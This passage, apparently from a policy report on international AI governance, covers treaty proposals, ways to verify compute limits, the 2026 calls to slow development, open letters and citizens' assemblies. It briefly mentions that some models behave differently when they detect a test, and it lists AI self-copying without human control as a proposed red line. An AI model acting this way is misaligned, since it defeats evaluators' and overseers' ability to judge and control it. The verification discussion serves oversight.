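- restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

This treaty would therefore ban training at the level of computing where Trager and colleagues would require a licence. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times that much computing to train.

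| Proposal | What governments give up | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Weaker rules, and free trade in AI with uncertified countries | Large markets, by staying out |
| Agency like the IAEA | Control over who enters laboratories and data centres | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Joint research body | Money and researchers, possibly their own frontier projects | The main funders |
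| Network | Very little | Nobody, but members can ignore it |
| US–China coalition | Large training runs and some AI research | The United States or China |

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful technology and the American lead, and would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk". Two governments would decide for everyone else what computing and research to allow, and would check compliance partly by interviewing scientists. The researchers consider this better than a race in which, they note, many experts see about a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who accepts that figure could reasonably accept the treaty's drawbacks, but a reader who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller may worry more about what the two governments would do with their new powers.

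### What inspectors could measure

Inspectors can check limits on the number of operations used in training because training requires a lot of specialised hardware. The number of operations is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the training time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A data centre with 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, while 16 of them would need almost five years. An inspector who knows where all the large groups of chips are can therefore be fairly sure that nobody is secretly training a large model. But 100 hidden groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if their owner managed to link them efficiently.

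New chips are the easiest to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. This seems more effective than searching for undeclared data centres later. To find chips already in use, governments would have to allow inspections of buildings or their power consumption. Secure devices on the chips could eventually do some of this monitoring, but in June 2025 they were at least two years away.

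Inspectors would also want to know what the chips are doing. A developer could declare a training run in advance and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors could then pick a few parts of the run at random, repeat them on their own chips, and see whether they get the same result. This would catch a false description of a declared run, but not a run on undeclared chips.

Limits on operations also become outdated as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then in two years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. A certifier would have to keep lowering the limit, and Trager and colleagues point out that it might need to know companies' best methods to set the limit well. On-site evaluators, who test models inside a laboratory, could measure dangerous abilities more directly. But these evaluators would also learn more secrets,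 and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

None of these measurements shows whether human oversight works or whether a government respects people's rights. Suppose a country declares every chip and allows evaluators into every laboratory. Its police could still use a small, fully licensed model to list everyone who attends protests, and its benefits officials could approve each AI recommendation without reading the file. To find out, auditors would have to look at court records and talk to applicants, lawyers and journalists, and they would learn little if those people were afraid to talk.

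Military AI would be another gap, since Trager and colleagues leave it out of their plan. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that national AI rules often exempt defence and security, which governments frequently regulate through unpublished documents. An outsider who finds no rules for a defence ministry's data centre cannot tell whether the rules are secret or do not exist. A government could therefore pass a civilian audit while training its most dangerous models in a military programme.

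### The 2026 calls to slow development

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted doubtful critics, including Giansiracusa, who thought the growing share of code written by AI showed only that the technology was helpful.

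On July 28, employees of the main AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the aim of building these tools in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

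A slowdown would need at least two governments, but the letter was addressed to only one. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. IFP, an American think tank, has suggested modest first steps that neither government would have to promise a slowdown before taking. The United States could use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying an agreement, while national AI institutes develop the technical methods. These methods could take years to develop, so it makes sense to start before anyone needs them.

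Amodei's plan of November 30, 2026, by contrast, consists of national measures. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, counted five kinds of regulation in it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but calls for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

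Congress could pass all of these measures without consulting another country, and they would give American public authorities much more control over AI development than the June executive order does. Elected legislators would also write the rules in public, whereas the White House's framework is unpublished. But the law would not slow Chinese laboratories. If the American lead is still about six months, two 90-day waits in one year would use it up. Amodei has asked for a crackdown on large-scale "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. That might protect the American lead, but it would give China no reason to slow down too.

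Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. This charge is more convincing for some parts of the plan than others. The duties to assess risks and host evaluators would favour large companies unless the law exempted small ones. The waiting period would mainly disadvantage the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, because their competitors could use the time to catch up. Critics of the plan can have commercial interests too. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to as many customers as possible.

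Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent supporters. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The suggested examples included launching nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance, and copying itself without human control. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

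Red lines are easier for the public to understand than a limit of 10²⁴ operations, but each needs a definition and a way to detect violations. This would be much harder for some red lines than for others. Evaluators can test whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer, but they cannot measure mass surveillance in a laboratory. China has already accepted UNESCO's text against mass surveillance and has kept its surveillance cameras.

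### Whether the minimum could include democratic values

A certifier whose minimum standards covered only safety would attract the most members. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had audited 187 countries, or 97% of its members, by January 2025, and it has never considered whether their governments were elected. The United States and China could both join such a certifier, and without them it would not cover most frontier AI laboratories.

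However, such a minimum would not be politically neutral. Every member would need the power to license developers and data centres, and a government could use that power to deny computing to a university that criticises it. Some governments have used money-laundering rules based on the FATF's standards to harass charities and campaign groups, a problem the FATF began to study in 2021. An AI certifier could likewise give respectability to a licensing system that a government uses against its opponents.

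Requiring free elections would exclude China. It would also exclude Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which the United States has accepted in Pax Silica. The requirement would also weaken the trade incentive. The exporting country in the earlier example joins only if certified countries buy more than 30% of its AI exports. If it sells 25% to democracies and 25% to non-democracies that meet the safety standard, it would join a certifier based on safety alone but not one that also requires free elections. Democracies could still restrict chips, but China would then have little reason to accept limits on its own laboratories.

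Governments could also set two levels of standards. Trager and colleagues expect that one set might apply worldwide while like-minded countries adopt stricter ones. Every member would license large training runs, and democracies could also require each other to guarantee human review and an appeal to an independent court. This would keep China as a member, but only the safety rules would protect people in undemocratic countries, who may need the right of appeal most.

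A few requirements could help them without asking any government to hold elections. The worldwide minimum could require regulators to give written reasons for refusing a licence, and could let the certifier publish its audits. Governments of all kinds already allow their aviation safety audits to be published. The certifier could also insist that its auditors interview people outside the government. This would be harder to get agreement on, and riskier for the people interviewed, who would still live in the country after the auditors left.

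## Who takes part in making international AI rules

Many bodies that shape international AI rules give little say to the people those rules affect, even when the rules protect those people's rights.

### Standards for a democratic process

Tallberg and colleagues separate the procedure for making global AI rules from the outcome, and ask whether each is at least minimally democratic. Writers on international institutions commonly judge the procedure by four standards:

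- Participation: people whom a rule affects can comment while negotiators can still change it.
- Equal say: influence does not depend on wealth or nationality.
- Accountability: rule-makers have to explain themselves, and somebody can replace them.
- Review: parliaments can reject a rule, and courts can strike it down.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations cannot be democratic, because voters are too far from the decisions to control them. He accepted that such organisations might still be worth having, but wanted people to count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage.

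Some people would leave the work to government negotiators, arguing that negotiators are faster, know more, and can offer concessions in private that they would never risk in public. After Chernobyl, governments agreed within months to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and it is not clear that a year of public hearings would have improved the agreement.

Negotiating in secret can save time, but that time can be lost if a parliament later rejects the agreement. The EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries negotiated ACTA, an anti-counterfeiting agreement, largely in secret. After street protests across Europe, the European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, and it never took effect. A parliament can reduce this risk by setting goals before the talks and voting on the result, while officials bargain privately in between. The final vote is a weak check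 on its own, since members who dislike one clause can only accept or reject the whole agreement.

### Company executives at the table

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to the G7 summit at Évian, along with several start-ups. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. At a working lunch, the executives and the leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

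The G7 leaders have good reasons to talk to these AI companies, which know things about their models that no government can find out alone. The companies would lobby the leaders anyway, and it is better that they do so at a publicly known lunch than in a private phone call. But the executives were discussing rules for their own businesses, and job applicants and hospital patients had no comparable invitation to discuss how AI affects them. Voters can remove the G7 leaders, but those leaders represent only about a tenth of the world's people. France improved this somewhat by including India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the summit's discussions.

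The AI for Good Global Commission gives companies a more permanent place. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, launched it in July 2026 with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, the heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Namibia and Togo, which are not members of the G7, also have seats.

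The commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It follows the model of an earlier UN commission on broadband, which publishes reports and targets but cannot bind anyone. Still, its members are prominent enough that their advice can influence how governments spend money. If the commission recommended that poor countries build more data centres, Nvidia could sell them the chips and Amazon could run the buildings. That might be the right advice, but a finance minister would want to hear it from someone who would not profit from it.

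Not all the political members add democratic accountability either. Kagame won Rwanda's 2024 presidential election with 99% of the vote after the authorities barred prominent critics from running.

### Civil society in committees and consultations

Tallberg and colleagues distinguish whether groups outside government have access to a rule-making process, whether they use that access, and whether they influence the result. They cite research finding that participation depends largely on a group's money or on the political system of its home country.

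Money affects who can help write technical standards. Regulators presume that a company following certain European standards complies with the AI Act, so the committees that write those standards have real power. The EU pays organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part, but only the national standards institutes vote on the final text.

A standards committee can be open to everyone and still hear mostly from companies, because taking part is expensive. If an expert spends one day a week on a standard for two years, or about 90 working days, and her time and travel cost €700 a day, the total is €63,000. A large software company can easily afford that, but it is more than a tenth of the yearly budget of a consumer group with €600,000, and the group may want to follow five standards at once.

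Access is easier at the UN, where anyone could send a written submission before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It is less clear how much influence the submissions had. Most groups other than governments ranked safety first and also gave high scores to transparency, accountability and human oversight, but neither safety nor human oversight was among the co-chairs' four areas of convergence. The co-chairs were looking for agreement, so this does not prove that they ignored civil society, but groups that wanted those subjects at the top gained little from taking part. At the next session, in May 2027, only governments will negotiate the "common understandings".

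Companies have other routes into the UN. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to brief the Security Council in September on what AI means for international security. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, complained that the Paris AI summit had included few public voices.

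### Four open letters

People who don't take part in these meetings often write open letters. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four from the second half of 2026. Pielemeier is not a neutral judge, because he directs the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression and privacy in technology and helps run the project behind one of the four, a letter on human rights.

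| Letter | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Standardised and enforced conditions for credible outside evaluation |
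| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | 141 academics, officials, company staff and civil society leaders | Independent evaluation under shared standards, so that countries can compare results |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | 84 academics, organisations and technical experts, mostly from the Global South | International human rights law as the basis for AI rules and cooperation |

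All four letters respond to the speed of AI development and call for independent oversight, and three also call for shared standards. But different groups organised them separately, and few people signed more than one. Pielemeier sees this as a lack of coordination among people with similar concerns.

The letters differ over which harms to prioritize. The employees worry that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The human rights letter accepts such concerns but argues that they should not displace attention to harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years. The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*, which announced the human rights letter with 80 endorsers, lists biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers,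 surveillance, and military uses that break the laws of war.

If a government wanted to use AI to screen asylum claims, the two letters on evaluation would help outsiders find out how often the system is wrong. The human rights letter would add the questions of whether the government should use the system at all and whether refugees can challenge the result. The employees' letter would have little bearing on the case, because such a system could be far less advanced than frontier AI.

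The letters also imply different processes. The employees' statement does not say who should decide when to slow down. The human rights letter calls for open, democratic law-making with deep involvement from people outside the companies, and warns against letting urgency get in the way of this. It opposes a single comprehensive treaty or global regulator, and supports several complementary initiatives, with the UN building agreement on a common minimum.

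That approach works for asylum screening, where countries can improve their rules one at a time, but it works less well for a slowdown, because a company that refuses to join could undo the others' efforts. The two letters are compatible if governments build the tools for a slowdown now while publicly deciding who may order one. But if laboratories come close to automating AI research next year, there may be no time for an open process in dozens of countries.

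None of these groups represents the public. The employees know the technology best, but most of them own shares in AI companies or hope to. Some evaluators could be paid for the evaluations they recommend. The signatories of the human rights letter include people from countries that the other debates often neglect, but nobody elected them either.

### One state, one vote

Poorer countries often face rules that other countries wrote. For example, Namibia had to satisfy the Financial Action Task Force to get off the task force's grey list, although it has no seat of its own there. An AI certifier built on this model could put many countries in the same position.

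According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel said countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it. Buying more AI from abroad would not close the gap in influence. At an expert meeting in July, more than one participant called the Geneva session the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

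In the UN General Assembly, each member government has one vote, so India's vote counts the same as Tuvalu's, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. The smallest countries could form a two-thirds majority with only about 8% of the world's population. This is unfair to individual Indians, but it gives small countries some protection against large ones. Assembly resolutions on AI also do not bind governments that vote against them.

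A more serious problem is that governments cast the votes, and some of them do not answer to their citizens. Freedom House rates fewer than half of the world's countries as free. Eswatini's delegate, for example, answers to a king when voting on AI and human rights, and Eswatini's citizens cannot replace either of them. Weighting votes by population would make this worse in some cases, since China's government, which does not have to win an election, would get about 17% of the total.

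Elected governments do not always represent their people's views on AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. Many of the adults polled probably voted on other issues, such as prices or immigration. The polls differed in how they worded the question, but an American diplomat who opposes any slowdown at the UN is probably not speaking for most Americans.

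Voters have even less say in the choice of the next Secretary-General. The Security Council, where five countries have a veto, recommends one candidate for the General Assembly to appoint, though the candidates did answer questions in live broadcasts. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, as saying the choice would show whether the UN "truly represents the more than eight billion people we serve". The choice matters for AI because the Secretary-General proposes the members of the scientific panel.

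Many EU laws need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A similar rule at the UN would stop tiny states from outvoting most of humanity and large states from ignoring everyone else. However, India and China have about 35% of the world's people, so together they could block almost anything, and undemocratic governments would still vote on behalf of their citizens. Excluding those governments would leave their citizens with no representation. Under a more modest reform, each government would publish its negotiating position and let its parliament debate it, although the debate would add little in a parliament without an opposition.

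### A global citizens' assembly

Where governments don't represent their people well, another option is to ask citizens directly. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and two colleagues proposed this for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

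*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) proposed a global assembly independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador. Landemore and Tang see two connected races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and compare both to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. The stag hunt is the assurance game that Arden and Belmar played.

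Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all parties believe, but not a world government. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk limits. A global assembly could be more credible because it would have no commercial or national interest to protect.

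Selecting members would be difficult. If a lottery gave every person in the world an equal chance at one of 1,000 seats, India would get about 178 seats, China 172 and the United States 42. Estonia would have only about a 15% chance of getting any. China's government would also have to let its citizens take part and speak freely, and any who criticised it would have to return to China afterwards. It is unlikely to accept a plan from a serving Taiwanese ambassador as neutral, however good the plan is.

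Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay she published alone in August, describes a longer route to a global assembly:

1. AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do, and produce a first draft of principles within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that the UN convenes. It can approve, change or replace the draft.

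The national assemblies would give Estonians a voice even if none of them won a global seat. The first step is the weakest, because the companies would run a consultation about their own regulation and their users are not a fair sample of humanity. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. She proposes breaking the results down by region and having people check them later, and points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. That precedent fits poorly with a plan she justifies by the shortage of time, since American women waited more than 130 years for the correction.

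A citizens' assembly would be better suited to setting values than to inspecting laboratories. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance for officials who must act quickly in an emergency, and could later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. For instance, citizens could decide that training must stop if a model can copy itself to other computers. Evaluators would test for this, officials would order the stop, and the assembly would later examine whether the officials had stayed within their powers. Ordinary people can judge how much risk is acceptable, but they would need evaluators to tell them whether a laboratory had exceeded that level.

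Landemore's August plan would produce principles with the same status as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. This threat might work on countries that buy chips, but it would not work on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. An assembly would also need the American government's help to carry out the threat against anyone else.

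### What earlier assemblies achieved

Taiwan has held the most promising national assembly on AI. In 2024, when Tang was still a minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about online advertisements that used AI to impersonate people. Tang recounts that it then selected 447 people to match the population. They met in groups of about ten, and an idea could go further only if the person proposing it persuaded the rest of the group. An AI system combined the proposals. 85% of members agreed with the package, and the others said they could live with it.

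Several parties in parliament supported the ideas, and a law passed that July made platforms verify their advertisers. According to Tang, impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Tang helped run the process and has an interest in its success, and the law's penalties probably did more to cause the fall than the way people arrived at the proposals. But the assembly helped produce a law that most people accepted, on a subject where a government could easily be accused of censorship.

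France's citizens' assembly on climate had less influence than Ireland's. From October 2019, 150 randomly selected people in France spent seven long weekends working out how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels in a socially fair way. They made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government weakened many others before the climate law of 2021. Members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens made 13 recommendations on climate in 2017. Parliament set up a special committee to examine them, and a national climate plan followed in 2019.

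Deliberation also works across borders, at least as a form of discussion. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a post by an advocate of such assemblies, counts ten European panels with a total of about 2,000 randomly selected members. In 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2021, a worldwide assembly on climate met online for 68 hours, with 100 members chosen by a lottery that reflected where people live. It presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but governments had not promised to do anything with it, and it had no visible effect on what they agreed.

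Companies can ignore such results as easily as governments can. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit partner collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Yet a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore wants the company to open the next version to the public.

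Some campaigners would start with something smaller than a world assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included the option of holding regional citizens' panels before AI summits and sending public delegates to them. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, sent the UN recommendations for its next dialogue in July. Panels like these could meet before the New York session in May 2027, but governments would need to promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing and give reasons for any they reject, a promise the worldwide climate assembly did not have.
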